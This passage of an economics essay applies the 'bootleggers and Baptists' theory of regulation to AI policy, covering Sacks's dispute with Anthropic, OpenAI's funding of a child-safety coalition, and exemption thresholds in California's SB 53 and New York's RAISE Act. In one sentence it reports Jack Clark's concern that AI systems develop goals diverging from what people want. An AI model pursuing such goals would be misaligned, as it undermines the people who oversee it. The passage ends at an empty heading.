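In the covert form, bootleggers do the moralising themselves. Yandle's 1999 article gives the example of a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for corn-based ethanol. When members of Congress from oil-producing areas attacked the subsidy, the National Corn Growers Association celebrated Earth Day 1998 by drawing attention to ethanol's climate benefits, and the subsidy survived.

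In the noncooperative form, the two groups want the same rule and pursue it separately. In Sincere's interview *'Bootleggers and Baptists'* (2014), Smith said the groups' interests could be aligned even if they did not realise it. They may also dislike each other. Boudreaux and Meiners describe anti-smoking campaigners who helped produce e-cigarette rules that benefited the tobacco companies they loathed.

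Cooperation begins when bootleggers support Baptist groups directly, for instance by giving them money. In the coordinated form, a politician brings both groups together. Smith and Yandle's example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses* quotes their view that President Obama reshaped the proposal to win health companies' support while publicly scorning them.

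A critic who alleges that bootleggers and Baptists are cooperating should be able to point to a payment or a meeting. Noncooperation leaves no such evidence, so it is easy to allege and nearly impossible to disprove.

Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, built a mathematical model of how much bootleggers should pay to subsidise the Baptists' lobbying. The payment buys an indirect moral argument, which makes a controversial rule politically easier to support. Shogren found that the best payment is greater than zero unless a particular set of conditions holds.

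A simpler model than Shogren's shows why the answer could be zero. Suppose a rule is worth V to a bootlegger, and that it passes with probability p(s) if the bootlegger gives s to the Baptists. The expected gain is V · p(s) − s. If it pays to give anything, the bootlegger should continue until

V · p′(s) = 1

where p′(s) is the extra chance of success from a little more money. At that point another dollar to the Baptists brings in exactly one dollar of expected gain.

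Let p(s) = 0.3 + 0.3s − 0.1s², with money in millions of dollars. If the rule is worth $10 million, the equation becomes 3 − 2s = 1, so the bootlegger pays $1 million and raises the chance of success from 30 to 50 percent. If the rule is worth only $3 million, the first dollar brings back 90 cents, and the bootlegger should pay nothing. An industry with $10 million at stake may also pay nothing. If four companies share that amount equally, each gets back only 75 cents on its first dollar and would rather another company paid, which is Olson's problem again. A payment would also be wasted if it led the Baptists' other donors to give less, or if its discovery ruined the Baptists' reputation.

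Shogren concluded that when private money flows through public-interest groups, it is extremely difficult to tell how much of their activity serves a private interest, and that existing estimates of such lobbying may be too low. But a campaign that nobody has paid for would look much the same, so the resemblance is not evidence that a particular group has taken money.

### The dry counties of Arkansas

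Arkansas offers a nearly literal example of this coalition. Its counties can vote to ban or allow alcohol sales, and liquor stores in "wet" counties lose customers when a neighbouring "dry" county legalises sales. Horpedahl's *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* (2020) uses campaign groups' mandatory disclosure reports to trace who paid for the opposition to legalisation. Most of the money came from existing liquor stores, and some came from religious organisations.

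To get a legalisation measure on the ballot in these elections, supporters need the signatures of 38 percent of registered voters. Since turnout is rarely above 50 percent, a measure that gets that far already has enough supporters to pass. Opponents therefore do best by challenging the signatures in court, which requires lawyers.

*Not So Unlikely Coalitions* (Jeremy Horpedahl, Cato Institute, 2021) compares two attempts to legalise alcohol sales in Sharp County, Arkansas. In 2008, two committees opposed legalisation. One raised about $18,000, mainly from churches, and the other raised about $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors in Missouri. Together they spent 94.5 percent of their money on legal fees. The case reached the Arkansas Supreme Court, and the courts rejected enough signatures to keep the measure off the ballot. In 2012, only a church group opposed legalisation.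 It raised about $11,000, spent more than three quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers, and lost.

Other counties followed a similar pattern. Opponents defeated eight petitions in seven counties in 2014 and 2016. Almost all of those counties had an identifiable liquor-store group, and one group raised more than $300,000. Of the 11 counties that have legalised sales since 2006, only Saline County had a large liquor-store group. The liquor stores there lost with $157,500 against more than $700,000 for the other side, most of it from Walmart.

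This is decent evidence that Baptists need bootleggers, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Liquor stores may pick the fights they expect to win, and the churches in Sharp County might have lost in 2012 partly because they bought advertisements instead of legal advice. Horpedahl cannot explain why the liquor stores stayed out that year.

It is much weaker evidence that bootleggers need Baptists. Moral arguments don't affect a judge's count of valid signatures, and in some counties the churches did not form a committee, though they often helped in other ways. In Faulkner County, where liquor stores spent $280,000, the local newspaper interviewed the president of the Baptist college as the voice of the opposition and did not mention the stores' money. That may have swayed some people who were thinking of signing, but we would need counties where liquor stores fought without church support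 to know how much it mattered.

### A test with federal regulations

McLaughlin and colleagues tried to test whether lobbying needs moral cover, using data from across the federal government. They separated "social" regulators from "economic" ones, much as Joskow and Noll separated health and safety rules from rules on prices and entry. A company can easily find a moral argument for a safety rule but may struggle to find one for a price floor. If moral cover makes lobbying more effective, lobbying should have a more positive effect on social regulation than on economic regulation.

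Their data cover 29 industries from 1998 to 2012. For each agency, they multiplied the number of restrictions in its rules by the probability that the text concerned a given industry, then compared the result with the growth in that industry's cumulative lobbying a year earlier. In the version of the analysis with the most controls, 10 percent growth in lobbying was associated with about 0.9 percent more social regulation and about 1.2 percent less economic regulation. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant in all five versions. The difference for campaign contributions was in the same direction but about a quarter as large.

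The result is consistent with Yandle's model, but I think it is only weak evidence for it. An industry that expects strict new pollution rules will hire lobbyists to fight them, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody in the industry wanted the rules. The paper acknowledges that causation could run in this direction and that it has no good way to rule this out. It argues that the correlation supports the theory either way, because companies would still be responding to political risk. But bootleggers in Yandle's model want the rule, so companies that lobby against it don't fit the model.

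The study also infers the presence of Baptists from the type of agency instead of measuring it, and the inference is sometimes wrong. For example, it counts the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an economic regulator, although the paper concedes that Elizabeth Warren's public campaign for the bureau fits badly with the assumption that financial rules lack moral appeal. The study does not check whether the extra restrictions made any company richer.

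### Could anything count against the model?

McKenzie remembers that Yandle's colleagues used to ask what was wrong with the argument, because it seemed "too neat and settled". One problem is that one can fit almost any rule to it afterwards, because somebody profits from nearly every regulation. One chapter in Boudreaux and Meiners's volume applies the model to the tyre-pressure warning light in American cars. It treats the safety campaigner Ralph Nader as the leading Baptist and the companies that could sell the equipment as bootleggers, and a similar story would work for smoke alarms.

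Baptists are just as easy to find, especially if bootleggers can supply the moral argument themselves. Olson used the American Medical Association as an example of a lobby for its members' interests, but Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* lists it among the Baptists who helped to pass the Affordable Care Act. Lee counts the Environmental Protection Agency as a bootlegger because environmental rules bring it staff and money. Smith and Yandle apply the framework to the 2008 bank bailout, as a review for the Independent Institute notes. If the need to save the economy counts as the Baptist there, even though voters resented the bailout for years, then any public argument for any policy would count as one.

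The evidence is similarly loose. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Blue Laws and Other Cases of Bootlegger/Baptist Influence in Beer Regulation* cites a study that found little change in fatal road accidents in states that repealed their Sunday sales bans, and concludes that bootleggers were behind these apparently useless laws. But a church could support a ban to keep the Sabbath, whatever its effect on accidents. If accidents had risen after repeal, bootleggers would still have profited from the ban, so one could have given the same explanation. Yandle lists prescribed technology and lighter duties for old plants as signs of a coalition, yet he counts the owl limits as a coalition success even though they had neither.

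The model can be tested if the researcher commits to a prediction in advance. One could list the companies that stand to gain from a set of bills, check which of them lobbied, and see whether the bills with both kinds of supporter passed more often. The Arkansas study comes fairly close to this. The model's predictions about what regulations contain can also fail, and sometimes have. In 1990, 13 years after the scrubber rule, Congress took roughly the opposite approach to the same industry by setting up a market in sulphur allowances, which let power plants cut emissions however they liked.

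Yandle predicted in 1983 that coalitions could fall apart when new technology, population shifts, unexpected costs or better information made a protective rule worthless to the companies it protected, as when microwave and satellite links offered better business than AT&T's old telephone monopoly. He therefore named energy and the Postal Service as likely candidates for reform. Congress freed natural gas prices over the following decade, but the Postal Service kept its monopoly on letters long after email arrived.

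The model is better at explaining resistance to repeal. Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, observes in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that companies generally say they want less regulation but often join coalitions against removing particular rules. She also finds that the moral arguments that win vary greatly between administrations. This is plausible, but it gives anyone trying to identify the Baptists in a coalition even more candidates.

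### Neither side has to be fooled

The model does not require the Baptists to be dupes, though some may be, and people who use it as an insult usually imply that they are. One Arkansas pastor who worked with liquor stores in 2014 said he had also "cooperated with Mississippi casinos to fight gambling in Arkansas". Another, in Jacksonville, said that he and the stores had been honest with each other. Both men wanted less alcohol sold and accepted help from people who wanted to sell it elsewhere. The liquor stores' motives do not affect whether the pastors were right about what alcohol does to a town.

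Other groups avoid associating with their commercial allies. After the courts merged the two lawsuits in Sharp County, a member of the church group said that taking money from alcohol interests had always been "out of the question", but the group still benefited from the work of the liquor stores' lawyers.

The public may benefit as well. Lee thinks bootleggers help pass more environmental policies than environmentalists could alone, but that these policies cost more and achieve less than they should. Whether the environment ends up cleaner depends in each case on how much worse the bootleggers made the rule, and on whether there would have been any rule without them.

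Yandle wrote that the bootleggers are "simply in it for the money". By definition they support the rule because it pays, but his predictions about lobbying and legal details depend only on the profit, so they also apply to bootleggers who believe in the rule. A liquor-store owner who believes that the next county is better off dry has the same financial reason to pay lawyers as one who doesn't care.

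## Who is cast in which role in AI, and who pays whom

### Three castings

Three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which used Yandle's model to criticize the whole campaign for AI regulation. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI start-ups. He said the Baptists were people who truly believe that AI threatens human survival, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source models. He thought the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

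Andreessen's evidence was an analogy with banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger. But this doesn't show that the law made them grow, and some had already grown during the crisis by buying failing rivals, as JPMorgan Chase did with Washington Mutual. Andreessen also didn't accuse any particular AI company. After he said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", an a16z spokesperson declined to tell Fortune (2023) which companies he meant.

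Andreessen added that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. This stretches the term, since a university researcher usually earns the same whether or not Congress acts. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links given for this charge and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI and some causes for concern. Andreessen accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough, and went on to argue that AI will not decide to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, with no goals of its own.

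Yandle himself, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, cast Altman as both Baptist and bootlegger. Altman's warnings supplied the moral appeal, and his request for licensing made him a potential bootlegger, because OpenAI would help set standards that everyone else had to meet. Yandle allowed that Altman might be altruistic ("who can know?"). He also cited as evidence the similar statements that Microsoft and Google soon made. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was too important not to regulate.

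Smith's statement supports Yandle's case because it endorses licensing, but Pichai's is general enough to fit almost any law. Yandle also wrote that major AI companies "quickly roared approval" of Altman's request, which leaves out that IBM opposed a new agency at the same hearing.

Yandle's more original point is a fear that AI companies will start to behave like a cartel once regulation begins. Older agencies studied a problem, issued a rule and often left it alone for years. AI regulation so far favours continuous consultation, including "sandboxes" in which companies try out new products alongside officials and advisers, and Yandle fears that competitors will learn what the others are developing. Yandle doesn't compare companies inside and outside a sandbox, but one could test the idea by checking whether those inside launch fewer new products, or more similar ones.

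The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is more careful about motives. It casts AI safety advocates, many of whom it considers "undoubtedly sincere", as the Baptists and established AI developers as the bootleggers. It argues that such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns. But it expects compliance costs to fall hardest on small and new firms whatever the motives.

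R Street's evidence is mostly about why developers would want protection from competition. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind. Companies under that much pressure have a reason to seek government protection, but R Street does not identify one that obtained a rule for this purpose.

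Some of the proposals that R Street attributes to fear of AI fit its account badly. A nationwide pause on building data centres would hurt AI developers, who need more computing power, and so would a law letting the government seize the assets of companies believed to be developing superintelligence. So some Baptists evidently want policies that no bootlegger would pay for. R Street prefers private governance and cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as models. The rating agencies are a discouraging precedent, because banks paid them for ratings and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis.

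### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a much more specific accusation in October 2025, in response to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the creatures in the dark are real. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems develop goals that do not quite match what people want, and partly because they were beginning to help build their successors.

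The essay's policy requests were modest and did not include licensing. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their platforms for harm to children and to mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman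 rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The dispute was largely about SB 53, the California transparency law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed, while OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. A week later, Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, and that it would make no sense for the company to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers.

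The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 burdens start-ups. The point about customers is weaker. Start-ups that build products on Claude add to demand for it, so Anthropic would want them to flourish even if it also wanted to keep rival developers out. One company is unlikely to have been mainly responsible for the frenzy, since R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in a single year.

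Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that both sides could be accused of hypocrisy. Sacks and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests, and Anthropic was expressing fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. The investor Reid Hoffman, Anthropic's best-known defender, called it "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it.

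In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Semafor technology editor Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". If so, Sacks was wrong about the fear-mongering, but not necessarily about regulatory capture. To establish capture, he would have needed to show that SB 53 served Anthropic at the public's expense, and Clark's essay is not evidence that it did.

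The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not impose the same constraints.

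Delay is a serious objection to licensing but not to SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and doesn't make them wait for approval. Kahn replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though it regulates them more heavily than the federal government regulates AI companies. He conceded that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Opening a restaurant also costs much less than starting a frontier AI company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many developers would survive strict rules.

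### Casting the opponents as bootleggers

Investors who oppose regulation also make a moral case and have money at stake. TIME reported that Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. In his essay, he calls developing AI a "moral obligation" to our children and warns that the greatest risk is Chinese dominance of the technology. Yandle could have described Andreessen, like Altman, as someone who supplies the moral appeal and stands to profit if it works.

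The venture capital firm a16z says it built its political programme to stand up for "builders and innovators" against advocacy groups that often help to entrench incumbents. In its policy agenda for small technology companies, it describes harmful government policies as the greatest threat to the start-ups behind American technological leadership, presumably including those it owns shares in.

The Baptists on this side would be people who value open innovation or national strength for their own sake. A possible example is Jon Decker, who runs the campaign group American Commitment. In *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argued that Anthropic wants regulation to protect its position and that America will beat China only through decentralised competition, views that someone with no investments could hold.

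However, a company that simply opposes a rule is doing ordinary lobbying, which needs no special theory. The reversed roles fit better when opponents of regulation want a law of their own. In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The moratorium would have saved AI companies money, and supporters could defend it as a way to keep America ahead. But new companies would have saved money as well as established ones, so the moratorium would not have created a barrier to entry, which suits investors in start-ups better than incumbents.

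Both sides can also appeal to national strength. Amodei argues that selling advanced chips to China threatens American leadership more than any state law does, and says that Anthropic gives up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. Decker counts restrictions on those chip sales among Anthropic's attempts to hold back competitors. Since nearly everyone in the debate can be cast as either a Bootlegger or a Baptist, looking for payments is more useful than assigning roles.

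### What a corporate grant buys

Funding an advocate can let them say more of what they already believe, or it can buy a position they would not otherwise take. The public has reason to care about both, but only buying a position makes the advocate's opinion worthless as evidence.

The best data on this come from other industries. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied comments from organisations to US federal agencies about proposed regulations. An agency must consider these comments before finalising a rule, and it may give more weight to a company's argument if an apparently independent charity agrees. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' foundations. Its sample had 892 companies, which made about 16,000 comments, and 11,002 nonprofits, which made about 52,000.

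A drug company and a patients' group might comment on the same rules simply because both care about medicine, so the researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair at other times. If the company had donated to the nonprofit in the previous year, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. The chance is small for any one pair. If it were normally 1 in 1,000, it would rise to 1.76 in 1,000. But companies support many nonprofits, and for about 10 percent of the average company's comments, a nonprofit it had recently funded commented on the same rule.

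Comments from a company and its grantee were also worded more alike than other comments on the same rule, especially in the year after a donation. The researchers checked that similarly worded comments did not take opposite positions. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment. This suggests that the company got more attention, though an agency can discuss an argument at length and still reject it.

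Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Under "comments for sale", nonprofits change what they say in return for money. For example, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, and the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Under "comments facilitation", a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and pays for them to speak up. A company's and a nonprofit's comments become more alike after the company donates, even within a narrow range of issues, which favours the first explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the company could be donating just when the nonprofit happens to agree with it.

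Facilitation can still mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the money. If a company funds only the nonprofits that agree with it, the regulator will hear from more of them and may overestimate how many independent groups hold that view. Some companies see value in hiding their role. A Monsanto executive, planning outside support for the company's weedkiller, wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background". Recipients sometimes object. After electricity companies funded local branches of the civil rights organisation NAACP and asked for their help with regulators, its national office publicly denounced the practice.

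Most corporate charity is probably not politically motivated. An earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3 percent of it may be, which is still two and a half times what companies give through their political action committees. Neither paper covers executives' personal gifts or corporate gifts made outside a foundation, because those are much harder to trace. The best-known payments in AI are roughly of these kinds.

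### A foundation and its fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, put the number of fellows at more than a dozen and described the foundation as tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on long-term dangers rather than on more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies.

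The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon describes its purpose as supplying the government with people who understand new technology, and does not present itself as a campaign about catastrophic risk. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it trains fellows, most with backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements.

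The connection to the companies is indirect. Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI early on, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and a grant to a nonprofit does not buy a share of its later profits. The fellows' work does not seem to serve OpenAI either. Some of them worked on export controls for advanced chips, and the Examiner notes that Altman has disputed one argument for such controls, that American companies lack chips.

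This funding seems to let people who already share the donor's concerns work in policy. That can be a powerful form of influence, because the donor doesn't need to change anyone's mind. A senator with a free expert on staff will probably hear more about the subjects that interest the expert. The senator can ignore the advice, but may not know who would have offered different advice if somebody had paid them to.

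Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy, depended even more on the same donor. Almost all of its funding between 2019 and 2021, $97 million, came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. One of its researchers, Ben Buchanan, went to work for the Biden administration while Georgetown kept paying his salary. The government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his government work. A centre with one main donor has a reason not to offend it, but to show that the donor had bought a position, a critic would need evidence like the dentists' change of mind after the Coca-Cola grant.

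### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

A better candidate for a bootlegger paying for Baptists comes from a California dispute over children's use of chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a child-safety bill that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, and the governor vetoed it. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed rival ballot measures, which they dropped in January 2026 in favour of a joint one, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* describes.

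Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure and called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The measure would require companies to use technology to identify children, give parents controls, and prevent chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. The agreement is not by itself evidence that OpenAI bought Common Sense Media's support, because two organisations with expensive rival campaigns have good reason to compromise.

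The campaign committee for the measure was the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort and was reportedly the coalition's only funder, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cited the Wall Street Journal for the pledge. Futurism reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, which asked child-safety groups across the country to endorse policies similar to ones OpenAI already supported.

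Several of these groups did not know who was behind the request. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* recounted the San Francisco Standard's findings that people involved in the coalition were surprised to learn of OpenAI's funding and that the leader of one nonprofit described "a very grimy feeling". At least two organisations withdrew. Some news coverage also gave the wrong impression that OpenAI and the coalition had been separate. An NBC Bay Area report, reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition.

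Anyone who searched California's campaign records could have learned of the funding. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company signed for the state's campaign regulator the day before the joint announcement, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. But a parents' group that receives a friendly email about child safety has little reason to search campaign filings, so the disclosure would have mattered in the email itself.

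OpenAI also had a private interest in the details of the measure. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations asked the company to withdraw it, arguing that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. If EPIC read the measure correctly, OpenAI could have gained a good deal from a law that also gave children some protection.

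OpenAI responds that it has long supported youth safety measures. In August 2026 it wrote to the governor in support of SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). The letter makes it harder to argue that the company opposes every rule in this area, though its lobbying in 2025 shows that it cares a great deal about which rule passes.

The coalition does not fit neatly into either kind of payment. The child-safety groups existed before OpenAI approached them, and they reported that the funder was concealed, not that they were offered money to change their views. OpenAI paid for a new organisation that could ask for their support without sounding like OpenAI. The groups may have agreed with every policy on the list, but they would have read it differently if they had known that a company facing lawsuits was paying for the campaign. OpenAI also lost some of the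 support it was paying for when groups withdrew.

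## When a rule hurts rivals more than the company that backs it

OpenAI had a direct interest in California's child-safety measure because families were already suing the company. A company can also profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs".

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The large company loses money faster than its competitors because it sells more. Raising competitors' costs, however, can be profitable immediately, because they sell less and the large company can increase its price or market share even if nobody goes out of business.

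Many of Salop and Scheffman's examples don't involve the government. In a dispute over coal mining, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for everyone, but it hurt small mines, which relied on labour, more than large ones, which relied on machines. They also mention product standards and other regulations, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

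### When a higher cost pays

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If a rule raises the fringe firms' costs, they sell less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. The dominant firm profits from the rule if, at its original output, its price rises by more than its average cost. It can usually profit more by adjusting its output.

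Suppose the dominant firm sells 100 million units a year for $20 each. Each unit costs $15, so the firm makes $500 million. A safety rule then adds $1 to its cost per unit but lets it raise the price by $3. The firm now makes $7 a unit, or $700 million, even after spending $100 million on compliance. Its customers pay $300 million more.

How far the price rises depends on the rivals and the customers. For small changes, Salop and Scheffman's condition implies that

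Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) · ε_s))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy ε percent less (ε is the elasticity of demand) and the fringe sells ε_s percent more.

Suppose the rule adds $4 to the fringe's cost per unit, the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 0.5 and ε_s is 3. The denominator is then 4/3, and the price rises by $3, as in the example. If ε is 6 instead, the denominator is 5 and the price rises by only 80 cents. That is less than the dominant firm's own extra cost of $1, so the firm would do better without the rule. Demand might be this elastic if customers could easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as an AI model they can download and run themselves.

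The model also allows for rules that hurt no company. If entry barriers protect an industry and its customers have few alternatives, a cost that falls equally on every firm can raise all of their profits. Customers may benefit too if the rule makes the product better. Salop and Scheffman count only the gains and losses of buyers and sellers, which leaves out any benefit to other people, such as a smaller chance of a cyberattack.

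### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

A safety report costs about the same to write whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, so it is largely a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrates on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a competitor that stays in business has no new reason to raise its price. The large company gains mainly if the cost drives competitors out or keeps new ones from starting.

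Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every company $10 million a year. These numbers are invented too.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $490 million | 2.0% | nothing |
| $50 million | 20% | nothing |

Without the exemption, the law would barely affect the largest company but might force the smallest to close. The exemption reverses the advantage, because the largest company pays $10 million that the smallest doesn't. That is only 0.1 percent of the largest company's revenue, too little to decide who wins the market. The exemption also creates a problem for the company with $490 million in revenue. If it grows to $510 million, it has to spend half of the added $20 million on compliance.

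A large company that wanted to use a safety law against start-ups should oppose exempting them, or push for a threshold low enough to cover them.

### Whom the California and New York laws cover

California's SB 53 uses two thresholds, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening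 smaller companies behind the frontier".

New York's RAISE Act will use the same thresholds when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that only build on other developers' models have no duties under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature first passed a version with a threshold based on spending on computing power, set at $100 million, instead of revenue. That version would have covered developers that train very large models but have no revenue, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the 2026 amendment replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold.

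One New York provision could still burden the smaller of the large developers more than the largest. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes large frontier developers fund the office that enforces the law, in "pro rata shares", but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If each company pays the same amount, a developer with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as Google.

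Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies subject to California's full duties at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model passes the computing threshold, which seems to be wrong. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two public models had passed it by April 2025, and forecasts that between 45 and 148 will have done so by the end of 2028. Some developers will have several of these models, but the computing threshold will probably cover many more companies than it does now. Smaller companies will then depend on the revenue threshold to spare them most of the work.

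The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records objections to sparing small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They said a small company could build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Since these groups represent many large companies, this looks like an attempt to raise small companies' costs. But the groups also wanted other changes before they would drop their opposition to the bill, and the governor's expert group had also criticized thresholds based on developer size.

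According to Amodei's reply to Sacks, Anthropic had itself proposed sparing smaller companies. Anthropic's Jack Clark also criticized the RAISE Act, calling some of its key definitions "overly broad/unclear". Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, which reports his remark, took it as a concern about smaller developers. So what Anthropic asked for gives little support to the accusation that it used these laws to burden start-ups.

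The accusation is stronger when the rivals are other large companies. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without the law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that already pays for such a programme gains if its competitors have to pay as well, but a company acting in the public interest would make the same request.

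The gain is probably small, because most competitors already had safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The law may still have made some of them do more. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.

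### How much compliance costs

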